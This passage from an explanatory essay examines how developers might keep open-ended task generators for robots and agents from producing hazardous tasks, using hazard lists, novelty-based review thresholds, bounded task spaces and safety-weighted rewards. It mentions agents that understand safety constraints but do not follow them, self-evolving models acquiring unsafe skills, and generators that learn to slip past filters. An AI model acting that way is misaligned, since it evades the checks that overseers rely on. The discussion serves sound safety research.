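Some of the change in these fields has causes other than evasion. Kamol and colleagues found that harmless Android apps had changed even more than malware since 2013, probably because programming tools and the operating system had changed. Developers of harmless apps had no detector to evade, which suggests that a fixed description can become outdated without an opponent. That case is more relevant to a task generator. The finding also complicates the malware results, since a classifier's F1 score can fall because harmless apps have changed as well as because the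 malware is new.

The malware studies may also underestimate how much a fixed classifier misses. They count an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flag it and as harmless if none do. Malware that every product missed counts as harmless, so a classifier that also misses it is scored as correct. Pendlebury and colleagues reduced this problem by using apps old enough for their antivirus verdicts to have settled, which usually takes about a year. A developer measuring coverage during a training run has no later verdicts to check against.

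The rates of decline don't transfer to task generators either, because the malware and drug figures are per year, while how fast a generator's output changes depends on how many tasks it makes and how different they are. A system that proposes thousands of tasks a day could change many times before anyone has reviewed the first batch, or it could spend the day on variations of a few bridges.

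## Whether broader definitions, updated lists or bounded task spaces restore coverage

A fixed list loses coverage when its entries are narrow, nobody revises it and the generator keeps producing hazards outside it. Developers can change these conditions by writing broader entries, adding entries during the run or restricting what the generator can express. They can also change the generator's reward so that it proposes fewer hazards. All four approaches can work, but each has drawbacks.

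### Entries that describe effects

The sample list for the R2D2 robot mostly names things, such as sharp objects and electrical equipment. A list could instead describe harmful effects:

1. Tasks that could injure a person or an animal.
2. Tasks that could cause damage nobody can undo.
3. Tasks that gain access to a place, a computer or information without permission.

Each broad entry can match infinitely many tasks, so the limit on what narrow entries can match doesn't apply. The first entry covers a person being crushed between a moving platform and a wall, a case the sample list missed. The third covers a puzzle about guessing a stranger's door code.

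Lists of effects can still have gaps. Pushing a box in front of an occupied room's only door can trap someone without injuring anyone, causing permanent damage or giving anyone access to anything, so the list needs a fourth entry for confining people. But there are far fewer kinds of harm than kinds of task, so a writer has a better chance of listing every kind of harm.

The simulated kitchen that Zhang and colleagues used for OMNI shows how narrow and broad entries differ. It contains eggs and a microwave, and the robot can switch appliances on. Suppose the generator proposes "Put an egg in the microwave and turn it on", and the list has two entries:

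- *Narrow:* no metal objects in a microwave.
- *Broad:* no task that could injure someone.

The narrow entry doesn't cover an egg, because an egg isn't metal. A developer could add an entry on eggs, but that entry wouldn't cover an unpierced potato, which can also burst. The broad entry covers both, provided the checker knows that a whole egg can explode in a microwave and scald someone.

The checker also has to account for whether the egg is whole, since microwaving a beaten egg in a bowl is ordinary cooking. The kitchen simulator records whether an egg is broken, but the success code might check only that the egg is in the microwave and the power is on. The robot could then succeed safely or dangerously, and the checker would have to either allow or reject a task that permits both.

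### Misses and false alarms

Suppose 1,000 proposals contain 100 hazards and one broad list entry covers all 100, so coverage is 100%. If the checker recognises 90% of the hazards and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless tasks, it flags 90 hazards and 45 harmless tasks, and the learner still trains on the other 10 hazards. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are hazardous, the same checker flags 9 hazards and about 50 harmless tasks, so about 85% of its warnings are wrong. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start dismissing correct warnings, as some reviewers at Anthropic did.

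Britain's ban on psychoactive substances had a similar weakness. It covered almost every new drug, but prosecutors still had to prove that a substance was psychoactive.

One compromise is to write rules about properties of objects. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of robots and other agents that use language models, starts with a database of object types that people have tagged with their risks. A program then fills the blanks in general rules with the tagged objects in a scene. If a stove and a washing machine both have the tag "dangerous appliance", each gets its own version of every rule about dangerous appliances. A new appliance needs only a tag, which is much quicker to write than a set of rules. But the tag belongs to the object, so a rule about microwaves in general would treat the whole egg and the beaten egg alike.

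Developers can also derive broad rules from specific cases. *SafeMind* (2025) uses a language model to turn descriptions of dangerous tasks into general rules that mention no particular object or situation. The rules still worked best on the type of risk they came from. A mixed set generalised better, and the agents completed about as many tasks whichever set they used. Rules derived from the hazards in a generator's starting tasks may therefore sound universal but work best near the start of the run.

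Developers can't rely on putting a broad rule in the generator's prompt, because a model may understand a rule and still not follow it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) tested agents that control a robot by writing code, with a safety constraint given only in words. The agents did not reliably act on constraints they had understood, and giving them ready-made skills could widen the gap between understanding and action. The least safe combination was GPT-6 Astra, the stronger of the two language models tested, with those skills. Ahn and colleagues put AutoRT's rules in the prompt and then filtered the proposals separately, because the proposals did not always follow the rules.

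### Adding entries during the run

A list can keep up with a changing generator if people add entries quickly enough. Let $h$ be the number of new kinds of hazard the generator produces each week, $a$ the number of entries reviewers add, and $b$ the number of new kinds an average entry covers. The list keeps up if

$$a\,b\ge h$$

Broader entries and faster updates can substitute for each other. If the generator produces 10 new kinds a week and reviewers add 6 entries that cover one kind each, 200 of the 500 new kinds are still unlisted after 50 weeks. If each entry covers two kinds, the same reviewers can keep up.

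Even a list that keeps up is always slightly out of date. If reviewers take two weeks to notice a new kind and write an entry, about 20 kinds are unlisted at any time. The delay matters more with a strict novelty archive, which admits each kind only once. The learner then trains on a new hazard before anyone lists it, and no later task matches the new entry.

Real archives can contain similar tasks. OMNI-EPIC, for example, produced several versions of its fetch-and-return task, so a list entry written after the first version could have caught the later ones. Updating lists also helped in drug control and malware detection. Where repeats are rare, reviewers have to see unfamiliar tasks before the learner receives them.

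Deleting a hazardous task after training may not be enough, because the learner has already practised it. In OMNI-EPIC, a developer could discard the policy trained on that task, but would also have to find any later policies that started from it.

### Reviewing the least familiar tasks

People can't review every task, but a program can pick out the proposals least like the tasks people have already reviewed. Generators with an archive already score novelty in a similar way, by comparing each proposal with the archive. The review system would compare it with the reviewed tasks instead and use the score to hold a task back.

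Somebody has to choose how unfamiliar a task must be to need review. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to choose this threshold for classifiers that may receive "aliens", which are examples from categories missing from their training data. The method needs a clean set of examples from known categories and an unlabelled mixture in which a fraction $\alpha$ are aliens. For a task generator, the clean set could be the tasks people have reviewed, and the mixture could be a batch of new proposals.

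An anomaly detector trained on part of the clean set gives every example a score, with higher scores for stranger examples. Let $F_0(x)$, $F_m(x)$ and $F_a(x)$ be the shares of known, mixed and alien examples that score no more than $x$. Nobody can measure $F_a$ directly, because nobody has labelled the aliens, but it follows from the other two:

$$F_a(x)=\frac{F_m(x)-(1-\alpha)F_0(x)}{\alpha}$$

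Suppose 10% of new proposals are aliens, and 90% of the reviewed tasks score 0.6 or less, compared with 81.5% of the new proposals. Then $F_a(0.6)=(0.815-0.9\times0.9)/0.1=0.05$, so sending every proposal that scores above 0.6 to reviewers would catch 95% of the aliens. In a batch of 1,000 proposals, reviewers would receive 95 aliens and 90 familiar tasks.

Liu and colleagues proved that with enough data, the method misses no more than a chosen share of aliens. If $q$ is the share of misses the algorithm aims for, $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for sampling error and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, the algorithm misses at most $q+\varepsilon$ of the aliens with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that each set contains more than

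$$n=\frac12\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

examples. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5% and 10% aliens, that is about 315,000 examples in each set. With 1% aliens, it is about 35 million.

Much less data was enough in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, aiming to detect 98% of aliens. It detected 96% with 1,000 examples in each set and 10% aliens, but only 71% with 100 examples and 1% aliens.

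False alarms varied more, with the method wrongly flagging between 3.6% and 26.9% of known examples on six standard datasets. The rate was even higher for handwritten digits, where 1, 3 and 7 were the known categories.

The guarantee also requires knowing the true $\alpha$ or an upper bound on it. An overestimate lowers the threshold, so the method catches at least as many aliens but raises more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated $\alpha$ by no more than one percentage point, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

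The hardest condition for a task generator to meet is that the mix of kinds of aliens must stay the same after the threshold is set, although their share may change. A generator whose tasks drift breaks this condition. Developers could reset the threshold every week using fresh proposals, but each guarantee would apply only to the generator as it was that week. Liu and colleagues also say that this type of guarantee makes no sense in adversarial settings, and a generator that learns to avoid a filter's rejections is close to adversarial.

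When an alarm flags an unfamiliar task, a training system can simply put the task aside until somebody has looked at it. A self-driving car has to respond immediately. In *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, Creighton (2018) interviewed Thomas Dietterich, one of Liu's co-authors, about what the car should do when it detects something unfamiliar. Slowing down and pulling over is often sensible, but sudden braking could cause a crash on an icy road.

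A task's familiarity does not determine whether it is safe, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the tasks below the threshold.

### Task spaces small enough to check

A developer can instead restrict the generator to tasks that people or programs have checked in advance. In POET's original obstacle courses, for example, checking the widest possible gap covers all narrower gaps if the danger increases with width. A generator with five parameters, each with 25 settings, can make about 9.8 million courses, and a program that checks 1,000 a second could check them all in under three hours.

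Small worlds can still contain too many layouts to check. On a seven-by-seven grid where each tile is either floor or lava, there are $2^{49}$ layouts, or about 563 trillion. A program that checked a million a second would need almost 18 years. But only 19,650 layouts have three lava tiles or fewer, so a developer could check those and limit the generator to three. A developer could also rule out some hazards from the tile types alone, since a world made only of floor and lava can't produce an electric shock.

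These checks cover the tasks, but they don't cover everything the learner might do in them, as the robot arm with the disabled gripper showed, or every skill it might learn from harmless tasks.

Bounding the task space reduces variety, as in the original POET. Removing a dangerous element can also remove useful training. If a developer bars simulated people from OMNI-EPIC, the robot can't practise tasks that involve hurting them, but it also can't practise guiding someone out of a building.

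Another approach leaves the tasks open and limits the robot's movements. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents improve the control policies of real robots and write reward functions for tasks such as inserting a pin or a zip tie. The robots must stay within fixed limits on position and motion, and any violation ends the attempt and triggers a reset. These limits can prevent many collisions whatever the task, but they don't cover hazards that depend on what the zip tie is fastening. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, such constraints protect only as well as the modelled rules, the system's interface and the specification allow.

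### Safety in the reward

None of these remedies changes which tasks the generator favours. Training the model of interestingness on human or AI feedback, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would do so. In the human version, which they call Open-Endedness with Human Feedback, people would judge some of the model's outputs and developers would fine-tune it on those judgements, repeating the process as needed. Zhang and colleagues did not test either version, and they say further research is needed into how well such methods would work.

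Unlike a filter, feedback can steer the generator before it proposes a hazard. But like a list, the judgements cover only the tasks that people have seen so far. A model trained on judgements about knives and stoves may or may not apply them correctly to a microwaved egg. Repeating the feedback during the run would help only if people judge new kinds of task as they appear.

How a reward combines safety with other goals also matters. *TRUSS* (2026), a paper on automatically generating reusable skills for AI agents, defines an objective that weighs a skill's improvement against its average risk across a set of safety properties. If there are ten properties and a skill is certain to violate one but safe on the other nine, its average risk is only 0.1. With equal weight on risk and improvement, this skill beats a completely safe one whenever it improves the task score by over 0.1 more. A developer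 could avoid this by rejecting any skill whose risk on any one property exceeds a limit, but the properties would still be a list that someone has to choose.

Developers can also build safety into the learner's training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. On these tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning earned high rewards while ignoring safety costs, and methods with a cost limit did better on safety. But the survey notes that a limit on expected cost can't certify any single action. For example, a limit of 0.1 per attempt would allow one accident with a cost of 10 in every 100 attempts.

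To find out whether a safer reward works, researchers would have to examine both the generated tasks and the model trained on them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses established safety benchmarks, including one with 400 harmful behaviours and another with more than 21,000 samples, to test models trained on Absolute Zero's self-generated coding tasks. The benchmark questions are fixed in advance, so a model could pick up an unsafe skill that none of them tests. The benchmarks also don't measure how many of the generated tasks were hazardous.

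### Staying close to known safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of behaviour already known to be safe. A novelty score would then have to reflect how close a task is to the safety limits as well as how far it is from earlier tasks. In simple worlds, designers could specify the limits formally. For tasks described in language, they suggest that another language model could estimate both novelty and risk. Sheth and colleagues offer this as a direction for research and report no experiments.

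The effectiveness of keeping each new task within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a safe task depends on whether the set of safe tasks can grow. If the set is fixed and the region around it is bounded, an archive that requires a minimum distance between tasks eventually fills the region, and the generator runs out of new tasks. If each approved task joins the set, the generator can move any distance in small steps, and after 50 steps it could be 50$\varepsilon$ from where it started.

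Suppose a robot learns to push a box to a target ten metres from the only door of an occupied room, and each new task moves the target one metre closer to the door. Each task is similar to one that reviewers approved, but in the last one the box blocks the door and traps somebody inside. A limit on how far new tasks can differ from approved ones would not catch this, because one small change is enough to create the hazard.

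Existing methods for safe exploration have trouble with such jumps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) say that these methods rely on prior knowledge and smoothness assumptions that don't hold in many important settings, such as autonomous driving. They proposed an automatic teacher that chooses among controllers for resetting the learner. The teacher doesn't require knowledge of how to do the task or how the environment works, and its choices improve with data on learners' progress. It worked in two test environments, but a developer would still need to know which situations require a reset.

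Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much each output may differ from the last, or how complex it may become. Such limits don't separate safe changes from dangerous ones either, but they can slow the generator enough for reviewers to keep up.

### Whether open-ended search can be controlled

These remedies would be easier to apply if developers could predict roughly where a run will go. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether open-ended search has regularities that would make this possible, and find the evidence from nature mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer an evolving population. But cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

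Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing each copy with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. The same experiment could test whether a hazard list based on a pilot run would cover the main run. If two copies each produced 50 new kinds of hazard and shared 40, a list based on one would cover 80% of the new kinds in the other, so a pilot run would be good preparation. If they shared only 5, the list would cover 10%, and a pilot run would be of little use.

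Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a simpler benchmark in which a novelty search must find as many new policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. The benchmark has a single, clearly defined hazard, so it would test whether a search can obey a rule but not whether the rules are complete. They say they can make few confident recommendations because the problem is complex and researchers have studied it very little.

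In *Alignment Newsletter #115*, Rohin Shah replied that open-ended search probably needs much the same safety work as other ways of building advanced AI with reinforcement learning. He expected the same kinds of problems, but with different levels of difficulty. This seems partly right for hazard lists, which can be incomplete under any training method. But a novelty archive makes the gaps matter more because it favours tasks unlike those already covered.

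The paper that defined open-endedness in terms of novelty and learnability describes open-ended search as a very ambitious form of exploration, and expresses hope that safe exploration methods and penalties for side effects can be adapted to it. It also says that some failures will probably be impossible to predict, and calls for safety measures that improve as new problems appear. This supports updating a list, though the updates have to arrive before the hazards cause harm.

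Sheth and colleagues are more pessimistic. They claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent with a public registry of skills. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users and 5,400 skills within 60 days, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. The example fits the claim but can't establish it, because they don't compare OpenClaw with a slower or less varied project.

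Limited reviewer time can create a trade-off like this. In the earlier example, 185 of every 1,000 proposals needed review, which would take just over nine hours at three minutes each. If the share of unfamiliar tasks doubled to 20%, the same threshold would flag 270 proposals, which would take 13.5 hours to review. With only nine hours available, the developer would have to slow the generator, reduce its novelty or let some tasks through unchecked.

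But a better detector would ease all three constraints. If it caught the same share of unfamiliar tasks but wrongly flagged only 2% of familiar ones instead of 10%, the original batch would take less than six hours. The trade-off is therefore real for a given set of tools, but it may not be inevitable.

Critics of this pessimism point out that open-ended methods can also make AI systems safer by generating varied attacks for them to practise against. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence. After this training, a Llama model's score for harmful responses on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 0.237 to 0.030, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general usefulness, also fell from 24.7 to 16.9. With supervised fine-tuning added, the AlpacaEval score was 22.0 and the harmful-response score was 0.080.

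Sheth and colleagues accept that robustness is an important benefit but argue that the same search can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The two positions are compatible. An attack generator could help developers find gaps in a hazard list, particularly if it were rewarded for hazardous tasks that the list missed. Developers would have to keep those tasks away from the learner, and people would still have to confirm that the tasks were hazardous.
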